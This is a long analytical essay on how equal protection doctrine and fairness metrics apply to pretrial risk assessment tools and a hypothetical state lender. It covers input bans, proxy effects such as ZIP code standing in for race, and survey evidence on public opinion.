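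The disagreement about sex and age is smaller than the authors suggest. They contrast regulations in Pennsylvania and California, which list both as risk factors, with regulations in Illinois and Oregon, which list neither. But the Oregon rule, as reproduced in Justia's *Oregon Administrative Rules*, names the Public Safety Checklist, whose first three risk factors are age, gender and age at first arrest, according to a National Criminal Justice Association document. Oregon therefore belongs with Pennsylvania and California. The Illinois regulation, which covers evaluations of sex offenders, directs evaluators to use "validated" tools but does not restrict the factors those tools may consider.

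New Jersey is also weak evidence for a ban. The statute that the authors read as a rule about inputs also requires the state's tool to collect each defendant's race, ethnicity, gender and financial resources. The legislature may have wanted that information only for checking the results, but it plainly did not want the tool's operators to be unaware of gender. The New York ruling on age, *Flores v. Stanford*, only let an expert inspect data. None of the rules the authors quote from these six states clearly forbids a tool from using sex or age.

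Pennsylvania had the most open dispute over using sex as a risk factor. Its sentencing tool adds one risk point for being male. *Pennsylvania’s Proposed, Questionably Constitutional, Risk Assessment Instrument*, an article written before the tool took effect, reports that in 2019 outside reviewers from Carnegie Mellon University recommended dropping gender. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing agreed in its written response, then voted to keep gender, with one member objecting. Sonja Starr had warned the commission that using gender "plainly violates the Constitution". The tool took effect on July 1, 2020, according to the commission's *risk assessment* page.

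The reviewers' analysis shows how removing an input can hurt one group without helping another. The tool sets its cutoffs by how far a score lies from the average. If the commission removed the point for being male, every man's score would fall by one, but the cutoffs would fall by one too, so no man would change category. Women's scores would stay the same, and the lower cutoffs would move some women out of the low-risk category and others into the high-risk one.

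State constitutions raise a further problem for the proposal. California's courts apply strict scrutiny to sex under the state constitution, as Nguyen and colleagues note in an appendix, citing *In re Marriage Cases* (2008). Yet California's regulation for its parole tool lists gender as a risk factor. Under California's own ranking, then, the rule that strict scrutiny keeps a feature out of the inputs is false. The agreement on race probably has more to do with the history of race than with its tier.

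### An experiment with 14 pairs of defendants

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) draws its evidence on public opinion from the experiment in which laypeople judged pairs of defendants. The experiment rests on the premise that if a good similarity function rates two defendants as nearly alike, people should find it unfair for a tool to give them opposite risk labels, so each judgment that the labels are fair counts against the function. If people call the labels fair more often after seeing each defendant's race, race makes the function worse and designers should leave it out.

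The researchers used Maryland court records and a simple model that predicted arrest for a violent offense within a year. From roughly 25,000 defendants, they chose 14 pairs with similar criminal records but opposite predictions. In ten pairs, the two people differed in race, sex and age group, and in the other four they matched on all three.

The study's 234 participants, all US residents with a bachelor's degree, each judged all 14 pairs. A control group saw only the current charge and the numbers of earlier arrests and convictions. Three other groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group. At the end, everyone said which features a tool should use as inputs.

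| Feature shown | Ratings of "fair" | Participants who wanted it as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54.0% | 91.5% |
| Record and race | 55.9% | 6.0% for race |
| Record and sex | 54.2% | 17.5% for sex |
| Record and age group | 58.5% | 35.5% for age |

The differences in the middle column could easily be due to chance. The largest, between age and the record alone, had a p-value of 0.064, or 0.38 after correction for six comparisons. The features may still have an effect. If we treat every rating as independent, the data are compatible with age raising the share of "fair" ratings by about 9 points.

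A bigger problem is that the control group called opposite labels fair 54 percent of the time. By the researchers' own test, the similarity function did badly before they added any demographic feature. Some participants may not have thought the pairs were alike. In one pair, both defendants had 15 earlier arrests, but the one labeled high-risk had two convictions and the other had one, a difference a reasonable person might consider important.

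A strong effect would also have been hard to interpret. Suppose participants had become much more willing to accept opposite labels after learning that one defendant was 20 and the other 45. Under the researchers' test, this would count against including age, but it could just as well mean that people see age as a real difference between defendants, which would be a reason to include it.

The study's best evidence that people regard age and race differently comes from the optional written comments. Participants mentioned age in 66 comments, and in 62 percent of these they used it to defend the opposite labels, mostly by arguing that a younger person really is a higher risk. Only 13 comments mentioned race. None of them used race to defend the labels, and in 11 the participant called the labels unfair without giving race any weight. These numbers are small, though, and the researchers classified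 the comments themselves.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the similarity function should count age and sex but ignore race. The ratings cannot support this conclusion, because none of the three features had a significant effect. It rests mainly on legal and policy arguments. Young people and men are more violent on average, so the researchers think it reasonable to treat age and sex as relevant to risk. They acknowledge that some studies also link race to aggression among young people, but cite another in which community disadvantage explained the racial difference. They argue that a gap produced by past discrimination should not make two defendants count as less similar.

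This is a good argument about race, but it is exactly the kind of reason that undermines the proposed order of the thresholds.

Another argument in *Effort-aware Fairness*, by Nguyen and colleagues, concerns defendants near 18. Juveniles have no constitutional right to a jury trial, and California's juvenile courts have accepted an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony, which its adult courts do not. Two people of nearly the same age could therefore have different conviction records for the same conduct. The researchers worry that a similarity function without age would treat them as very different and miss an unfair gap in their scores. But in a simple weighted distance, adding age can't reduce the distance between two people. Adding age would help only if the auditor examined the most similar pairs, because other pairs with larger age gaps would then move down the list. The paper's own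 similarity function used no demographic features.

The framework paper treats the experiment as partly confirming its order of thresholds. Most participants wanted sex and age excluded from the inputs, but the researchers concluded that the similarity function could still use them, so the paper infers that the similarity threshold must be higher than the input threshold. However, one of the researchers' reasons for including age was that it belongs to the rational basis tier. Their conclusion therefore partly assumes the tiers and cannot confirm a framework built on them. The researchers also did not ask participants about parity, so the middle threshold remains untested.

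Answers to the question about inputs fit the tiers better. Participants were least willing to use race, more willing to use sex and most willing to use age, which matches the courts' order. But a majority rejected each of the three. A rule based on those majorities would exclude even age, which is in the bottom tier, so the tiers would make no difference to which of the three a model may use. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a designer might still accept sex and age as inputs, because a 2018 study found that they help predict reoffending.

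### What public opinion can validate

In an earlier survey, reported in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans how fair it was for bail decisions to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. To learn the reasons for these judgments, they also asked participants to rate each kind on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, reliable or private, and whether a person could change it by choice.

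Among the 196 participants from an online work platform, about 95 percent accepted the use of current charges and of a defendant's own criminal history. But majorities called five of the ten features unfair:

| Feature | Called unfair by |
|---|---|
| Education and behavior at school | 71% |
| Social life and free time | 70% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% |
| Neighborhood safety | 64% |
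| Attitudes to crime | 51% |

None of the ten features was race or sex, and a court would probably give all of them rational basis review. A designer who relied on the tiers alone would therefore see no problem with several features that most people find unfair.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict from someone's ratings of a feature's properties whether that person would call the feature fair. Its predictions were about 88 percent accurate. People seemed to weigh the properties in similar ways and to disagree mostly about the facts, such as whether living in an unsafe neighborhood makes someone more likely to break the terms of bail. Better data could settle some of those disagreements.

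Relevance and choice also resemble the courts' criteria for suspect traits, so the public may agree with the courts' reasons more than with their ranking of traits. The survey had no questions about race or sex, so it can't show whether people apply those reasons to them. A literature review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), reports that respondents considered race a more unfair input than age or health status, which fits the tiers.

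Surveys like these can show whether the public shares the courts' ranking and whether people are likely to accept a particular tool as legitimate, but not how a court would rule. They are also a strange basis for equal protection rules, because courts developed closer scrutiny partly to protect minorities from prejudiced majorities. If public belief decides which features pass a threshold, a minority could lose its protection just when most people turn against it. For example, a survey in 1944 might well have found majority support for using Japanese ancestry to predict disloyalty.

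Public opinion is a better guide to which features to add to an audit than to which to remove. When people object to a bottom-tier feature, such as a friend's criminal record, an auditor has a reason to examine it even though no court would require this. The extra check takes little effort and removes nobody's protection.

### Traits that differ in kind

The single scale also assumes that traits differ only in how much scrutiny they deserve. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that fairness research too often treats race, sex, age and disability as values to plug into the same formula. One of her examples is a test for stereotypes in AI models. Its creators took statements about particular groups, such as the claim that women should not work in science, and applied every statement to every group. The test therefore included the claim that Asians should not work in science,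 which is nearly the reverse of a common stereotype.

Wang wants researchers to justify explicitly any method they carry from one trait to another, though she does not think every trait needs its own method. Sharing methods can help neglected groups, for instance when researchers use established measures of pay gaps to study disabled workers. She also cites the tiers of scrutiny as one way traits differ.

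Her argument matters most for the parity rule, because an auditor can't compare groups without first defining them. Age has no natural groups, and Wang criticizes a popular test of language models for comparing people over 60 with younger people when the main federal law on age discrimination at work protects people starting at age 40. Neither cutoff would suit a pretrial tool, which is more likely to count youth against a defendant. With race, the difficulty is often that a group is small. American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3 percent of the US population but 22 percent of Alaska's, so a comparison that is too noisy in one state may be reliable in another.

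Disability covers such different conditions that parity for the whole group can hide serious errors. Suppose 100 disabled defendants would not reoffend, 80 of them with physical disabilities and 20 with psychiatric ones. If a tool wrongly flags 8 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, its false positive rate for disabled people is 20 percent. That might match the rate for everyone else, even though the tool wrongly flags 60 percent of those with psychiatric disabilities.

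### A pretrial tool with seven features

The table applies the proposal to a state's pretrial tool. Each cell gives the result under the proposal, with current law in parentheses. "No rule" means that none of the laws discussed here names the feature for that purpose, although New York's phrase "any other protected class" might cover age or disability.

| Feature | Tier | Model input | Equal results across groups | Similarity function |
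|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict | Exclude (agreed) | Require, if the order holds (disputed) | Ignore (no rule) |
| National origin | Usually strict | Exclude (little evidence) | No answer (unclear) | No answer (no rule) |
| Sex | Intermediate | Exclude, going by the survey (divided) | No answer (unclear) | Count (no rule) |
| Age | Rational basis | Exclude, going by the survey (mostly allowed) | No answer (no rule) | Count (no rule) |
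| Disability | Rational basis | No answer (federal judges consider it) | No answer (no rule) | No answer (no rule) |
| Income | Rational basis | No answer (divided) | No answer (unclear) | No answer (no rule) |
| ZIP code | Rational basis | No answer (unclear) | No answer (unclear) | No answer (no rule) |

The entries for disability and income draw partly on the federal bail statute, which requires judges to consider a defendant's "physical and mental condition" and "financial resources". That statute governs federal cases, so a state tool need not follow it. Illinois and New Jersey differ on income because their statutes oppose discrimination by socioeconomic status. Illinois also names neighborhood, and California requires figures on risk levels by ZIP code, but neither state explains how large a gap would be too large. The last column has no rules because Nguyen and colleagues found no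 statute or regulation that applies individual fairness to these tools.

The proposal answers only 8 of the 21 questions, and one of those answers depends on the unproven order. It turns the tiers into ranges because features in one tier can deserve different treatment. Filling the gaps by copying from another feature in the same tier, such as giving national origin the same answers as race, would ignore any such difference.

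Treating disability like age would be riskier. The designer would exclude disability from the inputs but count it in the similarity function, so a disabled defendant and a non-disabled one with the same record would no longer count as fully alike. The tool could then give them different scores without failing the fairness check. That might be harmless if the difference led to more help getting to court, but not if it led to jail.

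A designer who bans age as an input to avoid punishing the young, but counts age in the similarity function, may allow much the same result. Suppose a tool that does not use age gives two defendants, aged 20 and 45, risk scores of 0.50 and 0.35. The gap of 0.15 must come from other inputs, such as length of employment, that may partly reveal age. If the similarity function ignores age, the defendants are at distance 0.05 and the gap fails the check because it is larger than the distance. If the function counts age, the distance is 0.20 and the same gap passes.

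## Intent, outcomes and proxies

A tool that leaves out age or race can still penalize young people or Black defendants through its other inputs. Strict scrutiny applies when a government classifies people by race or acts with a racially discriminatory purpose, whereas most group fairness metrics compare results regardless of intent.

### How courts look for a purpose

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a written test of verbal skill that applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had to pass. Fifty-seven percent of Black applicants failed it, compared with 13 percent of white applicants. The challengers did not claim that the department had chosen the test to keep Black applicants out. The Supreme Court upheld the test, holding that a racial disparity can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose but does not trigger strict scrutiny by itself. The Court accepted that the test predicted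 how recruits did in police training, although nobody had shown that it predicted how well they did the job.

A year later, the Court explained how to prove a discriminatory purpose in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A nonprofit developer wanted to build low- and moderate-income housing in a Chicago suburb where 27 of about 64,000 residents were Black, but the village refused to rezone the land. The Court told judges to consider how heavily a decision falls on one race, the history behind it, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedures or criteria, and what officials said at the time. Race need not be the only motive or even the main one. If challengers show that race was one motive, the government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The village won because it had zoned the area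 for single-family homes for years and had followed its normal procedures.

*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) made discriminatory purpose harder to prove. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above everyone else who passed, and more than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score for one job but ranked sixth on the list, behind five male veterans. Legislators almost certainly knew that the rule would keep women out of the best jobs, but the Court held that this knowledge was not enough to show a discriminatory purpose. A legislature must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

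Challengers can also win without proving a motive. *Beyond Intent*, a 2021 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that courts presume a rule is invalid if it openly classifies people by race or is an "obvious pretext" for doing so.

A risk assessment tool that does not use race can fail every common group metric and still face only rational basis review. For example, a tool might flag anyone with at least two earlier arrests. Two racial groups have 1,000 defendants each, and 300 people in each group will reoffend. But police arrest people in group $a$ more readily for the same conduct, so their arrest records predict reoffending less well.

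| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 250 of 300 (83%) | 140 of 300 (47%) |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 250 of 700 (36%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 250 of 500 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The tool fails demographic parity and both tests of error rates, and flagged defendants reoffend at different rates in each group. The groups' overall reoffending rates are equal, so they cannot explain these disparities. Yet the tool would pass rational basis review, because its purpose is public safety and flagged defendants reoffend more often than unflagged ones in both groups.

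In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on Georgia's death row relied on a study showing that death sentences in the state were strongly correlated with the race of the defendant and of the victim. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him because he had not shown that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, or that Georgia had kept its death penalty because of its racial effects.

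### What purpose means for a trained model

*Feeney*'s test of discriminatory purpose is awkward to apply to a trained model, which has no purposes of its own. *Beyond Intent* points out that the intent of the people who design or use the model is an imperfect substitute. A judge who reads a risk score did not choose the features behind it, and the designer of a complex model may be unable to explain how it produced the score.

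The designer's aim, which is usually accuracy, is still the closest thing to the intent that courts look for. A designer who deletes race and then looks for features that restore the lost accuracy comes closer to a pretext. Training can have much the same effect without anyone choosing it. If race helps predict arrests and ZIP code correlates with race, the training procedure will give ZIP code extra weight for that reason. But *Feeney* requires that a person wanted the harm to the group, and the training procedure minimizes error regardless of who bears it.

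Suppose an audit then reveals the figures in the table and the state keeps the tool. *Feeney* covers this decision too, because the Court spoke of officials who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action. The state would probably win if it kept the tool for its accuracy and tolerated the disparity. *Beyond Intent* cites Judge Guido Calabresi for a stricter view, under which a legislature violates equal protection if it enacts a significant sentencing disparity while aware of its racial impact. That is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, where the legislators also knew of their law's unequal impact. Officials who avoid audits for fear of creating evidence against themselves therefore probably worry too much, at least about the Constitution. An audit would matter more if the state then turned down an equally accurate tool with a smaller disparity and could not say why. Under *Arlington Heights*,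 a court could count that refusal as evidence of discriminatory purpose.

The choice of features can also be evidence of intent. *Beyond Intent* suggests that including neighborhood characteristics already known to cause a racial disparity may reveal an intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court drew a similar inference in *Bush v. Vera* (1996). Texas had drawn its congressional districts with a program that displayed racial data block by block but had voting data only for larger areas. Some district lines followed race in finer detail than the voting data could explain, so the mapmakers appeared to have used race as a proxy for party. A court could read a model's development records in the same way. These are often more complete than a legislature's records, and may show which features the designers tried, what they compared them with and what they dropped.

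### A test based on effects, and an objection

*Beyond Intent* proposes that people challenging a risk assessment tool should not have to prove intent to discriminate. It builds on jury cases, including *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). In that case, Mexican Americans made up 79 percent of a Texas county's population but only 39 percent of the people summoned for grand juries over 11 years, and the officials who picked the names had wide discretion. The Court held that a disparity this large, combined with a selection process open to abuse, was enough to require the state to explain the result.

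For a risk assessment tool, the challenger would have to show a racial disparity in its results and show that the outcome it predicts is open to racial bias. Arrest would qualify, since it depends partly on the police. The state would then need a neutral reason for the tool's design. Accuracy might be a good enough reason if the tool predicted exactly what the state cared about, but it would not be enough by itself if the tool predicted a biased proxy, such as arrest when the state cares about crime. Wisconsin could not defend COMPAS merely by saying that a feature helps to predict arrests. It would need a more specific reason, such as a link between age, maturity and reoffending. Having a human judge make the final decision would not protect the tool from challenge if the judge had consulted its score.

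The note distinguishes *McCleskey* on the ground that the death penalty study covered decisions by many prosecutors and juries, while a challenge to a tool concerns one system whose owner can be made to explain it. That distinction is fair, but the comparison with juries is weaker. If a county draws names at random from eligible residents, each group's share of the names should roughly match its share of those residents, so a large gap is suspicious in itself. Risk scores have no such baseline, because groups may really differ in how often they miss court or reoffend. The note also acknowledges that states have found it easy to give acceptable reasons in jury cases. It suggests that having to give reasons would at least push states to understand their tools and avoid needlessly opaque ones.

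Nachbar makes the general case against judging by results in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021). He argues that discrimination law is a "side constraint", a limit on how people pursue other goals rather than a goal to maximize. On this view, whether a practice is discriminatory depends on the reasons for it, and a disparity is at most grounds for examining them. In *Davis*, the Court feared that a test based on results would threaten "a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes". Nachbar sees a further danger that designers of algorithms will tune their models until the results are racially balanced. That would write race into the code, perhaps permanently, since there would be no obvious time to remove it.

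Nachbar argues that the people who use a program must explain its decisions, because inspecting even a fully transparent program cannot reveal the reasons for them, and that the threat of liability will encourage those people to have an explanation ready.

Nachbar and the note partly agree, since both would have a responsible person explain a disparity. But the legal process that Nachbar admires comes mainly from employment statutes, under which a disparity alone can require an employer to give reasons. Under *Davis*, a disparity alone does not entitle a defendant to reasons from a state that uses a risk assessment tool, because the state needs only a rational basis. The fear of invalidating many statutes is also a weaker objection to the note's proposal, which covers only risk assessment tools and lets a state keep any tool it can justify. The worry about tuning is more serious, because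 the easiest way to avoid explaining a disparity is to adjust the model until the disparity disappears. An auditor can reduce that temptation by treating a failed metric as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof that the tool is unfair.

### How a ZIP code can stand in for race

The first question is usually what each input contributes, and a small example shows why the answer is not obvious. Suppose there are two racial groups of 1,000 defendants each. The risk of missing court is 30 percent for everyone in group $a$ and 20 percent for everyone in group $b$. The area has two ZIP codes, and 80 percent of group $a$ but only 20 percent of group $b$ live in ZIP code 1. Where people live does not itself affect whether they come to court.

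A model that knows only the ZIP code will predict the average risk of the people who live there:

$$\text{ZIP code 1: } 0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 28\%$$

$$\text{ZIP code 2: } 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 22\%$$

These predictions are correct as averages but wrong for every individual, and the six-point difference between them comes entirely from race. The errors are largest for people who live where their group is a minority. A member of group $b$ in ZIP code 1 gets a prediction of 28 percent, eight points too high, because most of the neighbors belong to group $a$. A cutoff makes the disparity much larger. If judges detain everyone above 25 percent, they will detain 80 percent of group $a$ and 20 percent of group $b$, although the groups' risks differ by only ten points.

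Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, call this a proxy effect and give a formula for it. Let $Z$ be 1 for people in ZIP code 1 and 0 for everyone else, and let $G$ be 1 for group $a$ and 0 for group $b$. The true relationship in the example is

$$\text{risk} = 0.20 + 0 \times Z + 0.10 \times G$$

If the designer leaves out $G$, the model gives $Z$ a weight equal to its own effect plus a share of the effect of race. That share depends on how much the racial makeup of the two ZIP codes differs. Group $a$ makes up 80 percent of the defendants in ZIP code 1 and 20 percent in ZIP code 2, so the weight is

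$$0 + 0.10 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.06$$

This is the same six points. Deleting the race field has moved some of the effect of race into the ZIP code field.

Yang and Dobbie's main correction uses race in training but not in scoring. The designer first estimates the model with race included, so that ZIP code gets only the weight it earns by itself, which here is zero. When the model scores people, it ignores their actual race and gives everyone the average value of $G$, which is 0.5 because the groups are the same size:

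$$0.20 + 0 \times Z + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

| Defendants | Number | True risk | ZIP code only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group $a$, ZIP code 1 | 800 | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Group $a$, ZIP code 2 | 200 | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Group $b$, ZIP code 1 | 200 | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| Group $b$, ZIP code 2 | 800 | 20% | 22% | 25% |

The corrected model gives every defendant the same figure, 25 percent, which is the right result when the only available input is predictive solely through its link to race. The correction raises the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from four points to five.

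Groups can still have different average scores after the correction. Suppose ZIP code 1 is two bus rides from the courthouse, which adds ten points to the risk of anyone who lives there, whatever their race. The corrected model would keep those ten points, and group $a$ would average six points more than group $b$ because more of its members live in ZIP code 1. Yang and Dobbie accept such gaps because the underlying difference predicts missed court dates within each racial group.

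Yang and Dobbie also offer a second method, which trains the model only on white defendants and then applies it to everyone. This could help because discriminatory policing may have distorted white defendants' records less than others'. But the model would also apply any pattern peculiar to white defendants to people for whom it may not hold. Both methods use race at some stage. Yang and Dobbie think courts should permit this, though that is open to dispute.

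### The test on New York's records

Yang and Dobbie tested their methods on 264,379 New York City court cases from November 2008 to November 2013 in which judges had released a Black or white man before trial. About 16 percent of the Black defendants and 10 percent of the white defendants later missed a court date. Yang and Dobbie built a model with 11 inputs, similar to those in a widely used pretrial tool, and found that every input was correlated with race. They then simulated releasing the half of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

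| Model | Black share of people released | Released people who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Trains with race, then averages it out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trains on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

The researchers estimate that averaging race out would have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants across the city over the period than simply leaving it out, with 76 more missed appearances. That is a good result for the defendants, but the proxy effects were small. Leaving race out raised the Black share of people released by almost six points, while averaging it out added less than one more. If judges released 90 percent of defendants, averaging would add only 0.05 points.

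The correction did little because the weights of the other inputs barely changed. Being ten years older lowered a defendant's predicted risk by 2.8 points in the model without race and by 2.6 points in the model with it. The ZIP code example deliberately exaggerates the problem by making one input carry only information about race. In a city where ZIP code or income weighed heavily in the score, the correction could matter much more.

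The method also assumes that the records are accurate. If police gave Black defendants longer criminal records for the same conduct, averaging out race would not correct those records, and Yang and Dobbie say they know of no systematic way to fix such errors. They also could train their models only on people whom judges had released, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court.

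David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull later studied that last problem. Because New York assigned cases to bail judges almost at random, they could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In 2021, they reported that a model without race still recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They then built models that removed this gap by adjusting the inputs, and found that these were also more accurate than conventional ones. Their findings describe the system before January 2020, when the state ended money bail and pretrial detention for nearly all misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies.

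### Whether a proxy can be separated from race

Yang and Dobbie's correction assumes that a designer can divide a ZIP code's predictive power into a part attributable to race and a part that is not. The philosopher Lily Hu questioned this kind of separation in a 2023 article about what "race" means in algorithmic discrimination. On her account, where people live, how they are schooled and how the police treat them help make race what it is, rather than merely being correlated with it. A decision based on one of these social facts can therefore be a decision based on race, even if the data do not record race.

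The corrected model keeps the extra ten points for ZIP code 1, where getting to the courthouse takes two bus rides, and treats them as unrelated to race. But perhaps the city once confined Black families to that area and then never gave it a direct bus route. Difficulty reaching public buildings would then be part of what it has meant to be Black in that city, and a model that penalizes people for it would arguably be penalizing them for their race.

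The usual reply is that every useful feature correlates with some protected trait. All 11 inputs in the New York data were correlated with race, so a designer who had to give up every correlated feature would have no inputs left. This slightly overstates the problem, because with more than 264,000 cases even a trivial correlation is statistically significant. One of the 11 inputs, for example, was a property charge, which 10 percent of the white defendants and 9 percent of the Black defendants faced.

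The reply is a good objection to the claim that correlation is enough, but Hu's argument does not depend on that claim. A feature can correlate with race by coincidence without being part of what race is. Her argument does lack a test that an auditor could apply to each feature. Living in a formerly segregated neighborhood seems a strong candidate for being part of what race is, while holding a one-way ticket abroad does not. Criminal records fall in between, since they reflect both what people did and how closely the police were watching.

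Courts are unlikely to adopt Hu's view soon, because *Davis* would lose much of its importance. If using a neighborhood feature counted as classifying people by race, strict scrutiny would apply without any proof of discriminatory purpose. A designer can still ask how a feature came to differ by race before deciding whether to keep it.

### Equal risks of error

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) makes that history part of the metric. It uses "equal protection" for a moral principle from work on fair criminal trials and does not interpret the Fourteenth Amendment. The principle, which requires no proof of intent, is that people should run the same risk of a mistaken decision whatever their race, sex or religion.

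An equal risk of error is different from an equal error rate. In one example from Di Bello and colleagues, a jury convicts Black defendants too readily and prosecutors charge Black people on weak evidence. The two biases can cancel out, as they do in the following invented case. The jury convicts 20 percent of innocent white defendants, who are charged only when the evidence looks strong. It convicts innocent Black defendants 40 percent of the time on strong evidence and 10 percent of the time on weak evidence. If 100 innocent Black defendants face strong evidence and 200 face weak evidence, the jury convicts 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. That is 60 out of 300, or 20 percent, the same rate as for innocent white defendants. Yet an innocent Black defendant who faces strong evidence is twice as likely to be convicted as an innocent white defendant, and could fairly complain.

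Error rates can differ between groups even when an algorithm ignores group membership. Suppose someone sorts people into two rooms, and the people in one room happen to be more dangerous. An algorithm that gives everyone the correct risk score can have different error rates in the two rooms, even though changing rooms wouldn't change anyone's score.

To decide whether a risk is equal, Di Bello and colleagues ask what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group. They change the features that the protected trait helps to cause and keep the others fixed. In one of their examples, an algorithm uses age, and Muslims in the country are younger on average because many are recent immigrants. Being Muslim does not make anyone younger, so the algorithm does not treat Muslims unfairly. In another, an algorithm uses income, and employers discriminate against a minority. Without the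 discrimination, a wrongly flagged member of that minority would probably have earned more and so been less likely to be flagged. The second algorithm is therefore unfair, even though it treats everyone with the same income alike.

In the bus example, Di Bello and colleagues would call the remaining six-point gap unfair, while Yang and Dobbie would accept it. If housing discrimination put members of group $a$ in ZIP code 1, a wrongly detained member could say that they would probably have lived elsewhere and received a lower score if they had belonged to group $b$. Di Bello and colleagues would object even if no injustice lay behind the gap. They imagine a racial group whose members earn less because their culture rejects the "rat race", and still think it wrong for an algorithm to expose members of that group to a higher risk of error because of their income.

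In *Feeney*, "because" referred to a legislator's reason for acting, whereas their "because" refers to a chain of causes that may run through employers and landlords who have never heard of the algorithm. The designer has to know that chain, and court records alone rarely reveal it. Hu's objection also applies, because the method treats race as separate from income or residence and as a cause of them.

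The principle has a harsher consequence for risk assessment than for trials. Di Bello and colleagues distinguish evidence that a crime produces, such as a bullet at the scene that matches the defendant's gun, from predictors such as income, which exist before any crime. For innocent people, a bullet match need not be more likely in one racial group than in another, even if the groups commit crimes at different rates. Low income is more common in a group that faces discrimination, including among its members who will never commit a crime. A court can therefore convict on evidence the crime produced without exposing innocent people to unequal risks of wrongful conviction, unless a factor such as higher gun ownership in dangerous neighborhoods makes a misleading match more likely for one group. A risk assessment tool has only predictors to use, because a crime that has not happened yet leaves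 no evidence. If race has helped shape the tool's best predictors, its designer can make the risks of error more equal only by giving up some accuracy.

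## Measuring by race and correcting by race

An auditor cannot find a racial gap in a tool's errors unless someone has recorded the race of the people it scored. Closing the gap often means using race again, to train the model or set its cutoffs. But courts apply strict scrutiny to a government's use of race, whichever group it helps. Governments therefore have the most trouble correcting for race, the trait auditors have the most reason to check. A state could usually correct the same gap between young and old people in any reasonable way.

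### A state lender and two groups

Suppose a state agency lends money to small businesses. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 600 applicants in group $a$ and 400 in group $b$ would repay. The agency scores everyone from 0 to 100 and approves those who score at least 65. Of the applicants who would repay, it approves 480 in group $a$ (80 percent) but only 240 in group $b$ (60 percent). To approve 80 percent of the applicants who would repay in each group, the agency lowers the cutoff for group $b$ to 50.

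| | Group $a$, cutoff 65 | Group $b$, cutoff 65 | Group $b$, cutoff 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Bad borrowers approved | 80 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| Everyone approved | 560 | 300 | 440 |
| Approved people who repay | 86% | 80% | 73% |

The lower cutoff adds 80 good loans and 60 bad ones. It equalizes the true positive rate, which researchers call equal opportunity, but makes approval a less reliable sign of repayment in group $b$. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, use a similar example and say that separate cutoffs roughly equalize repayment rates. In this example, the lower cutoff moves those rates further apart.

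An applicant from group $a$ who scores 60 can now complain that the agency would have approved the same score from group $b$. The agency would also fail an individual fairness check that ignored group membership, because it gives different decisions to two people at distance zero. But under the single cutoff, good borrowers in group $b$ were twice as likely to be refused as those in group $a$. It is hard to say which complaint is more serious without deciding what equal protection is for.

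### Two views of equal protection

The idea behind the first complaint is anticlassification, the view that the government should not sort people by race for any reason. The second complaint fits antisubordination, the view that the law should protect disadvantaged groups and keep government from holding them down. School segregation violated both principles because it sorted children by race and kept Black children in an inferior position, so judges could condemn it without choosing between the two.

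Courts have to decide whether programs meant to help minorities may classify people by race. Seattle let students choose their high schools and used race as one of the tiebreakers when a popular school's racial balance was more than 10 percentage points away from the district's. The tiebreaker could help white or nonwhite students, depending on the school. The Supreme Court struck the plan down in *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop practicing it. In the 2023 Harvard case, he wrote for the majority that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it".

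Ho and Xiang describe these cases as a sharp turn toward anticlassification, the view that the government should stop classifying by race or gender. This description is too strong for gender, since states may still have separate sports teams for girls. It is also too strong for race if looking at racial data always counts as "classifying."

An equal opportunity metric doesn't fit neatly with either anticlassification or antisubordination. It sorts people by race, which is suspect under anticlassification, but it also gives a gap the same weight whether it hurts the disadvantaged group or the advantaged one.

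### Collecting race and reporting the gap

The lender is on safe legal ground if it only records race and publishes the 80 and 60 percent figures, since nobody gets or loses a loan because of the report. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) points out that governments routinely collect demographic data without facing legal challenges. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote in the Seattle case, wrote that schools could track enrollment and performance by race without triggering strict scrutiny. In a 2015 housing case, a majority of the Court similarly said that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a government's efforts to reduce racial isolation. A lender's main legal obstacle is federal credit law, which restricts when it can ask applicants about race.

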